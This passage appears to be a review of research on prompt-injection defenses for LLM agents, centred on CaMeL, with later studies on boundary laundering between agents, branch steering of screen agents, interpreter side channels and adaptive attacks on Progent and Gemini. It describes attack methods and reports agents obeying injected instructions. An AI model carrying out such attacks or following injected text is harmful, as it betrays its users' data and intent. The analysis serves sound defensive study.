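One excluded threat is misleading text. A stranger could write in the meeting notes that the group had decided to drop a supplier, and a user who asked for a summary would get a false one. The agent would not have misused any tool or sent data to the wrong place. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Debenedetti's team explicitly listed preventing this as a non-goal. Tallam and Miller describe a worse version, in which the summary repeats an instruction hidden in a document and the human reader follows it. Such an attack falls outside the threat model and would not break CaMeL. But people increasingly act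 on what agents write, so the exclusion covers a good deal of possible harm.

The team also conceded that CaMeL is vulnerable to side channels, which leak information through program behavior that the policies don't control. Tallam and Miller give the example of a loop that requests a web page as many times as a secret number. The requests contain nothing secret, but whoever runs the page can learn the number by counting them. An error can also leak a secret if it occurs only when the secret has a certain value.

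Narisetty and colleagues report that Debenedetti's team demonstrated two working side channels against its own system, CaMeL. One used an indirect dependency between values, and the other used an error that the attacker could trigger. The team also discussed timing leaks, which its implementation reduces. But Tallam and Miller claim in their abstract that CaMeL "omits side-channel concerns". Narisetty's account is more believable because it describes the individual attacks and quotes the team's conclusion. Tallam and Miller's reference for CaMeL also gives the title of an unrelated paper about poisoning training data.

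Finally, Debenedetti's team conceded that users have to specify and maintain policies, and that people who face too many approval requests get tired and start agreeing to everything. Willison had predicted the same thing in 2023. He now adds that even the security researcher Troy Hunt had recently fallen for a phishing attack while jet-lagged. Willison also says that he finds security policies hard to think through, despite two decades in the field.

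User fatigue matters a lot in this design because the user often makes the final decision. If Bob's address is not in the contact list, the document can go to an attacker unless the user reads the address before clicking. Narisetty and colleagues identify a class of tasks with this problem. If a user asks an agent to read an email and add any meeting request to the calendar, untrusted text has to lead to an action. CaMeL asks the user to approve that action.

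The CaMeL paper's title promises to defeat prompt injections, and the team wrote that its approach "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark". The SecAlign team had also made a bold claim and added caveats later. But it warned only in general terms that future attacks might work, whereas the CaMeL team described particular attacks that would.

### The reported results

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks under attack, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without a defense. No injection covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. Tokens are the word fragments for which model providers charge.

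With a loss of seven percentage points, CaMeL kept about 92% of the undefended agent's usefulness. That loss is small compared with that of PIGuard, which nearly halved the number of completed tasks, though in tests with a different model. However, the loss depends heavily on the setup. Tallam and Miller, writing in mid-2025, give CaMeL's completion rate as 67%. Garby and colleagues found that turning on CaMeL's policy checks halved the number of AgentDojo banking tasks it completed.

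The tripled token count makes the agent slower as well as more expensive. Tallam and Miller estimate that an agent might need more than ten seconds to process ten emails, because the quarantined model has to read each one. They suggest saving plans for common requests and using ordinary software to extract data from documents with a fixed format. They claim these measures halved time and token use in internal tests, but they don't give enough detail for anyone to check.

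The absence of successful attacks on a benchmark is weaker evidence of security than it looks. If an agent resisted all 629 security cases in AgentDojo and the cases were independent, the formula given earlier would put the true attack success rate below about 0.5% with 95% confidence, but only for attacks similar to those in the benchmark. Meta SecAlign also looked strong on AgentDojo until Nasr's team attacked it adaptively. Any reason to expect CaMeL to do better against a determined attacker therefore has to come from its design.

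### Giving up the general-purpose agent

In June 2025, Debenedetti and Tramèr went further in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, written with a larger group of co-authors (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025). The group thought a general-purpose agent built on today's language models was unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees. They asked instead which useful agents a developer could build if the agents did not have to handle arbitrary tasks.

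"Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections" is based on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action. The paper describes six designs that follow this principle and restrict the agent to different degrees.

| Pattern | How the agent works | What injected text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
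| Plan, then execute | Fixes its list of tool calls before it reads any data | Change what goes into those calls, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | Has a separate model read each document and return a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document wrongly included |
| Two models | Plans with one model and reads untrusted text with another | Change a value that the planning model handles unseen |
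| Code, then execute | Writes a full program before it reads any data, as CaMeL does | Change values in the program, unless a policy prevents it |
| Context minimization | Removes the user's request before composing the reply | Influence the steps taken before the removal |

Small tasks show the differences most clearly. Suppose a user asks an agent to email today's schedule to their boss. An agent that plans first commits to reading the calendar and writing to the boss's address before it sees any calendar entries. A hostile entry can then change the text of the email but not its recipient. If the user wants all of this month's invoices sent to the accounting department, a map-reduce agent has a separate model look at each file and answer only whether it is an invoice. A malicious file can cause the model to label it an invoice, but its author could have achieved the same result by putting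 a real invoice in the folder.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply the patterns to ten applications, including a customer service chatbot and a tool for screening résumés. In each case, the restrictions limit what the application can do. The chatbot, for example, can direct a customer to the page for changing a password only because a programmer put that action on its list. In a post about the paper, Willison (2025) found the work more credible because the researchers accepted such an unpopular trade-off.

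Not every design in the paper comes with a guarantee, although the abstract promises "provable resistance to prompt injection". In the software engineering example, a quarantined model reads untrusted documentation and turns it into a strictly formatted description for the agent that writes code. The paper argues that an injection is unlikely to survive this formatting, which limits function names to about 30 characters. Willison wondered whether an inventive attacker could fit a dangerous suggestion into a name that short. Examining the architecture alone can't settle that, so this design would need the same kind of adversarial testing as a model-level defense.

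### What would prove each claim wrong

An attack success rate of 2% measures how often certain attacks succeeded against a certain system. One more successful attack does not contradict it, because the rate already allows for some successes. The 96% that Nasr's team reached against Meta SecAlign refuted the natural conclusion that the model would resist other attacks about equally well, but even that result did not contradict the original measurement.

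CaMeL's guarantee covers every text an attacker could inject, including those nobody has thought of yet. A single text that added a tool call to the plan would refute the guarantee if its conditions held at the time. Debenedetti's team therefore took a greater risk of being proved wrong than researchers who report a low average attack success rate. Willison values the design because its guarantee covers every attack text. He considers a detector that stops 99% of attacks a failure, because an attacker's job is to find the other 1%.

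The conditions can also make the claim impossible to refute. If an agent sends a confidential file to the wrong person, its developer can always reply that the policy must have been wrong, because a "right" policy would mean one that would have stopped the attack. A fair test requires the developer to publish the policies before the test and to count any harmful action they permit as a failure of the whole system, even if the interpreter worked perfectly.

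Cryptographers have dealt with conditional guarantees before. In the late 1990s, when the American standards agency NIST was choosing a new encryption standard, the designers of one candidate cipher, DFC, offered proofs of security against certain attacks within a mathematical model. According to the *Status Report on the First Round*, other researchers then used attacks from outside the model against weakened versions of DFC and against ciphers of the same general type. DFC's designers conceded that their proofs did not ensure security beyond the area they covered, but maintained that the proofs still added some. CaMeL's side channels raise the same difficulty because its data-flow tracking does not capture them.

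Anyone with the code and enough computing time can repeat a measurement of attack success, but extending the result to new attackers requires new attacks, and that search is never complete. A reader can check control-flow integrity by studying one program and confirming that nothing the quarantined model produces can reach the privileged model. This takes expertise, and Garby's team showed that flow tracking can go wrong in subtle ways, but the reader does not have to anticipate every future attacker. The policies are the hardest part to verify, because the right policies differ between organizations and change with every new tool.

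### CaMeL on the rubric

The table applies the seven items used for the model-level defenses to CaMeL's original evaluation.

| Item | Met? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Precise threat model | Fully | States which inputs are trusted and excludes misleading text |
| Adapted attacks | Partly | The team built two side-channel attacks on its own design, but the headline test used fixed attacks |
| Adequate budget | Not at all | A static benchmark gives the attacker no chance to learn from a failure and try again |
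| Human attackers | Not at all | The headline test relied on AgentDojo's prepared attacks |
| Reliable scoring | Fully | Software checks whether the agent carried out the attacker's goal |
| Measured cost | Fully | Reports completed tasks and extra tokens |
| Openness | Fully | The team released its code and described attacks that worked |

CaMeL scores well overall but is weakest on testing against an active attacker. DataSentinel did more of this testing in its main experiments. Debenedetti, CaMeL's first author, had also led the development of AgentDojo, the benchmark used for the paper's headline result. For this reason, Narisetty and colleagues warn that confidence in CaMeL and similar systems is premature, although they credit Debenedetti's team with publishing attacks on its own work.

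The team's reliance on a static test is partly justified. The privileged model never reads injected text, so rewording that text thousands of times should not help an attacker add a step to the plan. A static test is enough to catch crude implementation mistakes and to measure how much ordinary work the agent can still do. But it is not enough to test the policies. An adaptive attacker who knew them would look for a harmful action they allow, or for a false value that a tired user would approve, and AgentDojo's fixed attacks were not designed to find either.

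## How the system-level claims held up after publication

Later tests of CaMeL have found many problems, but most do not contradict what Debenedetti's team claimed. Suppose a company runs its email assistant on CaMeL and a user's invoices still reach a stranger. The attacker may have used a weakness that the CaMeL paper describes, or the company may have built a kind of agent that the paper never discusses. The guarantee itself may also have failed, even though the user's request was trustworthy and the policies were correct. Alternatively, the invoices may stay private, but the assistant can no longer do its job.

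The findings therefore fall into four classes: limits the authors had named, settings they had not addressed, losses of usefulness, and failures of the guarantee. Only a failure of the guarantee would mean the central claim was wrong.

### A forged document that the user asked the agent to obey

AgentDojo recorded two successful injections in CaMeL's original evaluation, according to Garby and colleagues. In one, the user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but an attacker had changed the file. Debenedetti's team had placed this case outside the threat model. The other was a scoring error. The agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the quotation contained the text that AgentDojo counts as evidence of a successful attack.

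Garby's team then tested its own agent, Randori, on AgentDojo's banking tasks with three models. The team wrote Randori in a small programming language for which it had proved by machine that labels on data follow the data everywhere. Two of 1,296 attacked runs failed, and both involved the same forged payment file.

A proof can't remove this weakness. The real instruction and the forged one would come from the same file and carry the same label, so a system that tracks only where data came from can't tell them apart. Randori could block the attack if the researchers removed its ability to mark chosen data as trusted, but then it couldn't do the legitimate version of the task either. The CaMeL paper had named this limit, and it seems to apply to the whole approach.

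### When one agent instructs another

Many companies now divide a job among several agents. A coordinating agent takes the user's request and passes parts of it to specialists, each of which treats the coordinator as its user. Peters-Gill and colleagues, who include the CaMeL co-author Ilia Shumailov, found that such a system is not secure even if every agent in it runs CaMeL.

They built a system with a coordinator, an agent that reads a database and an agent that sends notifications. A user asked it to send a colleague a summary of some job applications on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database to email the applicants' details to an outside address.

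The database agent fetched the records without obeying the instruction, because its planning model never saw the records. The coordinator summarized them, also without showing them to its planning model, and put the summary in its message to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole message as a request from its user and added a step to its plan that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. The researchers call this boundary laundering, because untrusted text becomes trusted when it passes from one agent to another.

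They also proved that the problem arises in any hierarchy of two or more agents where at least one tool returns untrusted data and a user can ask an agent to use one tool's result in a later call. If the agent with that tool has a subordinate, some request will make it put the untrusted result into the subordinate's instructions. If it has only a superior, the superior can ask for the result and include it in a second instruction to the same agent. Either way, untrusted text can shape a plan. The proof shows that every such system has some dangerous request, but not that ordinary requests are dangerous.

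To measure how often the problem arises, the researchers divided AgentDojo's tools among groups of specialist agents and ran 949 attack cases on each of five models.

| Model | ASR without CaMeL | ASR with CaMeL on each agent | ASR with the extended version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
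| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The 0.2% in the middle column is about nine successes in 4,745 attempts, all of them through boundary laundering. The benchmark's attacks were not designed to exploit the boundary, so the rate measures how often an ordinary injection gets through by accident. An attacker who knew about the gap would probably succeed much more often. The job-application attack is therefore more informative, although it is a single example.

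The extended version, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output. The receiving agent's program can use the data, but its planning model cannot read it. On 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance work, applying CaMeL to every agent lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and the extension lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, CaMeL lowered it by 13.4 points and the extension by another 0.85.

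Running CaMeL on each agent stops some attacks on groups of agents. The researchers repeated a published attack in which text in a public database makes an agent query a private database, and the attack failed in all five trials. Five trials are too few to rule out a success rate as high as 45%, so the design is better evidence, because it keeps the public text away from the planning model.

The authors had not addressed boundary laundering. CaMeL's guarantee assumes that the user is trustworthy, which does not hold when a coordinator passes on a stranger's words. The experiments also ran without any policies. A careful developer could have treated a message to another agent as a sensitive action and written a policy against including untrusted text in it, which is close to multi-CaMeL's built-in rule. Still, a company could easily have assumed that a system made entirely of CaMeL agents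 was as safe as each agent alone.

### Agents that work through a screen

A computer-use agent looks at screenshots and then clicks and types as a person would. It normally checks the screen before every action, but CaMeL's planning model has to finish its plan without seeing the screen. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), including Shumailov, Florian Tramèr and Nicolas Papernot, tried to reconcile these two approaches.

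Their planning model writes a program that covers many situations in advance. A quarantined vision model describes the screen, another quarantined model compares the description with the situations in the plan, and the program takes the matching branch. For example, if a cookie banner is in the way, the program closes it before continuing. The programs averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and about four branches for CaMeL's programs on AgentDojo. About half of the steps were fallbacks that never ran.

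They tested the design on OSWorld, a collection of realistic tasks in programs such as Chrome and LibreOffice. They report that it retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. That figure comes from the agent completing 62 of 109 tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5 when it had five attempts at each and needed to succeed only once. On a single attempt it completed 31, or 28.4%.

The 109 tasks appear to be those that the same model had completed without CaMeL. OSWorld counts another 30 tasks as successes by default. Adding these gives 139 out of 369, which matches the undefended agent's score of 37.7%. That agent was limited to 15 steps, and its published score with 50 steps is 58.1%.

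The reported improvement of up to 19% for small models also depends on repeated attempts. With UI-TARS, a small open model, the CaMeL version scored 29.0% on the full benchmark with three attempts, compared with 24.4% for the undefended agent. Its single-attempt results work out to about 22%, slightly below the undefended score. Foerster and colleagues acknowledge that the multiple-attempt figures are an upper bound, because reaching them requires some way to pick out the successful attempt. In real use, a failed attempt might also send a message or delete a file before the next one begins.

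On a single attempt, the stronger agent completed about 70% fewer tasks with CaMeL than without it. Better planning can reduce this severe loss of usefulness. With general instructions to the planning model, the UI-TARS version completed 11 of 60 tasks within three attempts. It completed 35 when the researchers told the planning model to observe, verify and then act, and explained how to handle common obstacles.

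The same team then attacked its own system. They assumed an attacker who controls part of a web page, such as an advertisement, knows the user's task and the agent's tools, and can roughly predict the plan. In branch steering, the attacker here misleads the vision model so that the program takes a harmful branch or clicks in the wrong place.

One attack imitated a cookie notice inside an advertisement, so that the agent clicked through to the attacker's site while trying to dismiss it. The other altered an advertisement's pixels, much as older attacks on image classifiers did, so that the vision model returned the wrong coordinates. The researchers built two checks against such attacks. One compared the vision model's answer with the page's underlying code, and the other used independent models to verify it. The code check caught the false cookie notice in simple image banners but missed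 it in banners that contained their own web code. The independent models had difficulty blocking false notices without also blocking legitimate pages. They also missed the pixel attack, even when the team made them strict enough to raise many false alarms.

CaMeL normally uses a policy to handle corrupted values, but the team ran these tests without one. A policy can restrict a tool that sends email because the tool has a recipient and a known purpose, but a click has only a position on the screen, and the same click might close a window or approve a payment. The successful attacks therefore occurred in a setting the CaMeL paper had not addressed, although it had described the underlying problem of corrupted data. Control-flow integrity also protects less in this setting, because if the plan lets a vision model decide where to click, an attacker can do a lot of damage without changing the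 plan.

### Tasks that nobody can plan in advance

In some tasks, an agent can find out what to do only by starting work. For instance, a shop may ask for a code that it has just emailed to the customer. In *AgentDyn*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2026) count only six such tasks among AgentDojo's 97. In each of the 60 tasks in their own benchmark, the agent must revise its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from an outside source. These tasks take about seven steps on average, twice as many as AgentDojo's. Combining them with 28 attack goals gave 560 attack cases.

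CaMeL completed none of the 60 tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison. The comparison with other defenses uses GPT-4o, except in the row for Meta SecAlign, which is itself a trained model.

| Defense | Tasks completed without an attack | ASR, fixed attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Prompt sandwiching | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Meta SecAlign | 55.0% | 9.0% |
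| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks, so its attack success rate, which was also zero, is not an achievement. Li and colleagues attribute this failure to CaMeL's fixed plan, which cannot accommodate an action that becomes necessary only after the plan is made.

The score of zero is a fair measure of how CaMeL, as released, performs on work of this kind, but it is less clear that every agent with a fixed plan would do so badly. The benchmark consists entirely of the tasks that suit CaMeL least, and the main comparison used older models. Foerster and colleagues more than tripled their agent's results by teaching the planning model to prepare for obstacles. A planner could prepare for an emailed login code in the same way, but not for an instruction whose content nobody could predict.

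The AgentDyn researchers also suggest that training the model might be a more practical defense, because Meta SecAlign remained useful and allowed only 9% of attacks. That comparison overstates Meta SecAlign's security. The researchers used one fixed attack template and acknowledge that their attacks are weak against the newest models. The adaptive search by Nasr and colleagues had already succeeded against Meta SecAlign 96% of the time on AgentDojo.

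One way to recover the lost usefulness is to let the agent depart from its plan. *DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), like CaMeL, starts with a plan made from the user's request alone. The system automatically allows actions outside the plan if they only read data. If an action would change something or contact someone, a language model judges whether it fits the user's request. Another model removes instructions that conflict with that request from what the agent has read.

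On AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, DRIFT cut the attack success rate from 30.7% to 1.4%, and it reports that its usefulness exceeded CaMeL's by 18.9% without an attack and 15.5% with one. But an attacker who can fool the judging model can get a harmful action approved, so part of DRIFT's security again depends on a model behaving correctly. The results came from fixed attacks, which provide little evidence about that risk.

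Three people, including the first author, worked on both DRIFT and AgentDyn, so the papers' agreement that CaMeL performed poorly is not independent confirmation. However, the same three also co-wrote PIGuard and published a result in which it completed only a tenth of the tasks. The benchmark therefore did not simply favor their own work.

Policies reduce CaMeL's usefulness even on tasks that it can plan. Garby and colleagues ran 16 banking tasks three times each. With the policy checks off, CaMeL completed 32 of the 48 runs with GPT-5.2 and 34 with a second model, MiMo-v2.5. With the checks on, it completed 18 with each model. The confidence intervals are wide because there were only 16 different tasks, but another group found a similar drop with an agent it built in Haskell. That agent completed 15 of 21 Slack tasks without comparable rules and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the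 same conditions. A real user could recover some of the lost tasks by approving blocked actions, at the risk of approving a harmful one.

CaMeL is an even poorer fit for agents that work through a command line. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 long tasks, such as debugging software and deploying systems, with 56 kinds of attack hidden in files, program output and similar places. On average, a judge model counted 19.6% of attacks as successful, while software checks counted 15.4%. The agents did everything through a single tool that runs any command, so a CaMeL policy could not simply permit or forbid the tool and would have to account for what each command does. The planning model would also have to write code to process output without knowing its format in advance. A developer could apply only part of CaMeL's design to such an agent, so a poor result would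 not refute the original guarantee.

### Faults inside the guarantee

Garby and colleagues found the only faults in these studies that affect the guarantee itself, all of which concern the tags that CaMeL attaches to data. One is the gap described earlier, in which a step the program skips can reveal a secret.

A second fault may matter more in practice. If a program inserts an untrusted value into a longer piece of text, CaMeL's interpreter treats the result as trusted. Programs often insert values this way, such as a name into a greeting or a summary into an email. A correctly written policy that forbids untrusted text in some field could therefore let it through.

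The third fault lies outside the interpreter. When a program fails, CaMeL asks the planning model for another version and tries again, but the interpreter does not track what happens between attempts. Suppose a policy blocks the program only if a secret number is above 5,000. Whether the program is blocked then reveals whether the number is above 5,000. Each new attempt can test a different threshold, and about 14 attempts are enough to identify a four-digit PIN. Debenedetti's team had recognized that error messages could carry information between attempts and had censored them, though without a formal guarantee, so this leak overlaps with a limitation they had named.

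The CaMeL paper promised security only with a sound interpreter, and warned that its own might contain bugs. But the interpreter is part of the defense. A user can supply a trustworthy request and a company can write good policies, but neither can be expected to find a missing tag. It is therefore fairer to count these faults as failures of the guarantee as implemented, though a better interpreter could fix them.

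Peters-Gill and colleagues accept the criticism about skipped steps and say that multi-CaMeL has the same fault because it uses the same interpreter. Their system could therefore fail to detect that an instruction to another agent depends on untrusted data. Multi-CaMeL does not retry failed programs, so the leak between attempts does not affect it.

None of this work shows an attacker using the faults to steal something through an ordinary prompt injection. When Garby's team ran CaMeL with its policies on, no attack succeeded in 588 completed runs, while five succeeded in 622 runs with the policies off. But the runs used AgentDojo's fixed attacks, which were not designed to exploit missing tags.

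The test was also easier than the number of runs suggests. The 16 banking tasks and nine attack goals make 144 pairs. In 97 of them, the attack needs an action that would never appear in a plan for the user's task, such as a payment when the user has asked only for a summary. A fixed plan should be enough to stop those attacks, so only the other 47 pairs test the policies.

Two attacks nevertheless succeeded among the 97 supposedly easy pairs when the policies were off. The user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file exactly. The planning model wrote a program that read each instruction and called whichever tool matched it, so anyone who could edit the file could choose among all the tools. The agent still formally had control-flow integrity, because every possible call was already in the plan. This gave no protection in practice, since a fixed plan limits an attacker only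 if it allows a narrow set of actions.

No attack in these studies added an action to the plan of a single CaMeL agent, so none refuted the claim of control-flow integrity. The claim about data is weaker because it depends on tags that the interpreter sometimes gets wrong.

| Finding | Class | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Agent obeys a forged payment file | Limit the authors had named | CaMeL's authors, then Garby and colleagues |
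| Untrusted text becomes another agent's instruction | Setting not addressed | Peters-Gill and colleagues |
| Attacker steers a screen agent between branches | Setting not addressed | Foerster and colleagues |
| Screen agent completes 28.4% of tasks on one attempt | Loss of usefulness | Foerster and colleagues |
| No open-ended tasks completed | Loss of usefulness | Li and colleagues |
| Policies nearly halve completed banking tasks | Loss of usefulness | Garby and colleagues |
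| Interpreter loses track of secret or untrusted data | Failure of the guarantee | Garby and colleagues |
| Repeated attempts leak a secret | Failure of the guarantee, partly named before | Garby and colleagues |

CaMeL's original authors helped find both settings in which its protection falls short. Outside specialists in programming languages found the faults in the interpreter. Researchers in that field have decades of experience in tracking information through programs.

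### The attack that system-level defenses have not faced

Narisetty and colleagues argue that researchers are trusting fixed benchmarks for system-level defenses, repeating the mistake they made with model-level defenses. No independent study has tested several system-level defenses against an attacker who knows each defense and keeps adjusting the attack.

The paper's abstract overstates the problem by claiming that researchers have validated every one of these systems only on static benchmarks. The body of the paper mentions attacks that the CaMeL team built against its own system and adaptive tests by Progent's creators. But the paper's narrower complaint that the systems lack independent and systematic testing is sound.

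The comparison with model-level defenses has limits, though, because wording an attack better doesn't help against a fixed rule unless a model still makes part of the decision. Narisetty and colleagues recognize this difference and say they have no evidence that system-level defenses would fail in the same way.

The researchers tried a small version of the missing test on Progent, which checks every tool call against a list of permissions. A language model writes the list and can extend it as the agent works. The researchers attacked this model by disguising the harmful action as a routine step that someone had already authorized, hoping the model would add the action to the list.

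The agent and the permission-writing model were both Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo groups and repeated the whole experiment three times.

| Tasks | ASR without a defense | ASR with Progent, standard attack | ASR with Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
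| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

The adaptive attack did worse on average than the standard one, which suggests it was a poor attack. Narisetty and colleagues think the gentler wording they used to persuade the permission-writing model also made the agent less likely to obey. They kept to a single handwritten template, whereas an attacker who was adapting would have noticed this problem and tried something else.

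The average also hides a rise in the banking tasks, where the adaptive attack succeeded about twice as often. The researchers dismiss the increase as within one standard deviation, but it was 1.8 points and the larger of the two standard deviations was 1.3. However, the increase amounts to only about four extra successes in 216 attempts, too few to establish that the attack worked better. The three repetitions used identical settings with almost no randomness, so their close agreement shows that the experiment is repeatable but provides little evidence about other tasks or attacks.

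The workspace tasks could not test Progent, because the small model did not follow the injected instructions even without a defense. With Progent, the average share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many calls to a language model.

The study has not been peer-reviewed, and its authors work for a company that builds security tools of this kind. They acknowledge the weak model, the small sample and the single attack, and they describe the result as consistent with their hypothesis without claiming to have proved it. The study is a useful first trial, but it should hardly change estimates of how well Progent would resist a determined attacker. It did not test CaMeL.

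The branch-steering attacks by Foerster and colleagues come closer to the missing test of CaMeL's design. The attackers knew the defense, predicted its plans, shaped their attacks around its checks and steered the agent. But they attacked a version without policies, in a setting where policies are hard to write. Narisetty and colleagues propose a broader protocol in which the attacker knows the policies, tries to forge the origin of data, looks for side channels and tricks users into approving harmful actions. For CaMeL, this would mean turning the policies on and having real people answer its approval requests, an experiment none of these teams has run.

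## Whether the caution comes from the author or from the design

CaMeL's authors named specific attacks that would still work against it, and several of them had spent years attacking machine-learning systems. It is tempting to connect the two facts. The argument for doing so has three premises:

1. Breaking defenses teaches a researcher what a strong test is.
2. Researchers who have learned this test their own defenses just as hard.
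3. The specific caveats in papers on system-level defenses result from that habit.

A researcher can know what a strong test is and not run one, and a paper can contain careful caveats for reasons unrelated to its authors' past attack research.

### What attackers learn from attacking

There is good evidence that attack researchers learn to distrust a failed attack. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023), Carlini and others tested the automated attacks then available for language models on cases where they knew that an input that would break the model existed. Even the best attacks failed to find it, and the researchers concluded that such attacks were too weak to tell a robust defense from a useless one.

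Three months later, another experienced group drew a more hopeful lesson from the same weakness. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested standard defense ideas from image research against GCG, then a new attack. Their senior author, Tom Goldstein, had earlier co-written a paper on bypassing certified image defenses.

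One of the ideas was a perplexity filter. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a language model, and GCG's strings are mostly gibberish. The filter rejects a prompt of n tokens if

−(1/n) Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ≥ T

Here p is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it, and T is a threshold. A stricter version checks every stretch of ten tokens separately. Both versions caught nearly every GCG string. Jain's team then adapted the attack to search for strings that were fluent as well as harmful. Too much weight on fluency made the attack fail. The best compromise used a ten-token string and succeeded 52% of the time. Measured separately, it passed the stricter filter 32% of the time. The filter also flagged almost one in ten ordinary requests.

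Jain and colleagues called filtering promising. They argued that robustness against a white-box attacker was too strict a standard for language models, since companies such as OpenAI keep their models' parameters secret. They proposed limiting the attacker's computing budget instead, and warned that better search methods might soon change their conclusions.

Later tests supported the warning more than the optimism. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind tried a perplexity filter on text that Gemini, Google's language model, retrieves while working for a user. They set the threshold to flag 1% of harmless text, and the best attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Two of their attacks used language models to write injections in ordinary prose, so the need for fluent text was no obstacle. Jain's team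 had also paraphrased prompts before the model read them, which cut GCG's success rate on one model from 79% to 5%, but paraphrasing helped only slightly in Google's tests. The exact rates aren't comparable, because Jain's team tested jailbreaks and Google's tested prompt injections.

Jain's team had learned from experience to attack its own filter and to doubt the result, but it could not predict from that experience which kind of attack would come next.

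### How Google attacked Gemini

The Gemini report is the best evidence that attack researchers test their own work strictly. Jamie Hayes, who co-led the project, had led a 2017 paper on detecting whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Ilia Shumailov and Milad Nasr had also led attack papers. According to the report's list of contributions, which most defense papers lack, Hayes designed attacks and ran evaluations, Shumailov worked on the early attack designs, and Nasr gave general guidance.

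In the scenarios the team reported, a private detail such as the user's passport number appears earlier in a conversation. The user then asks Gemini to summarize an email or calendar entry that the attacker wrote. The attacker wants Gemini to send the detail through a second tool call but knows neither the detail nor the conversation. A single injected text therefore has to work across many conversations that the team kept out of the search.

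The team used TAP and two attacks that need the model's output probabilities, Actor-Critic and beam search. In Actor-Critic, one model proposes injections and another suggests improvements. Beam search adds random tokens and keeps those that make success more likely.

Google trained Gemini 2.5 partly on successful attacks, paired with the answers the model should have given. The team first replayed 1,799 prompts containing attacks written for Gemini 2.0, and the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. It then ran the searches again, directly against Gemini 2.5:

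| Attack | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The training examples included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Shi and colleagues wrote that without the adaptive attacks they would have overestimated the model's robustness.

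Their summary still makes the defense look a little better than it is. They report an average reduction of about 47%, but the figure is in percentage points, averaged across the six comparisons. As with Circuit Breakers, the average obscures the result for the strongest attack, TAP, whose success rate fell by only 5.4 points in the calendar scenario.

The researchers tested eight other defenses around Gemini 2.0. In 16 of 24 combinations of attack and defense, an attack adapted to the defense did at least as well as one prepared without the defense. In the other eight, the adapted attack did worse, which a less experienced team might have taken as a sign that the defense was strong. Google's team suspected that the defenses had merely disrupted the attack's search, much as obfuscated gradients had in image classifiers.

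One of the best of the eight defenses was a reminder, placed after the untrusted text, not to reveal private information. It held TAP's success rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 in the calendar scenario, and to 6.2% when combined with Gemini 2.5. The team warned that this defense probably fits its simple test too closely and could hinder users who want to share such information.

Other attack researchers have not held their own defenses to this standard, even though they know what a strong test is. The Meta SecAlign paper came out two months after the Gemini report and also described training a model on attacks, but it relied on fixed benchmarks and GCG for testing. The Gemini results show how misleading that choice can be. Beam search, which resembles GCG, failed completely in the calendar scenario where TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time.

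### Who built FIDES and Progent

CaMeL's specific caveats could come from its authors' history or from its architecture. Separating the two explanations requires system-level designs by people who had never led work on attacks. FIDES, from Microsoft, and Progent, from a group led by researchers at Berkeley, don't meet that condition because both have authors who had led such work.

FIDES's first author, Manuel Costa, comes from systems security, and some of his co-authors specialize in side channels and machine-checked proofs. But co-author Ahmed Salem had led a 2018 paper on extracting information about a model's training data, and co-author Mark Russinovich had led a 2024 paper on jailbreaks that unfold over several turns of conversation. Progent's senior author, Dawn Song, had also been senior author of a 2017 paper showing that combining several weak image defenses does not produce a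 strong one. Both teams therefore count as having attack experience if one qualified author is enough, but apparently not if only the first author counts.

### FIDES has an exact guarantee and an easy test

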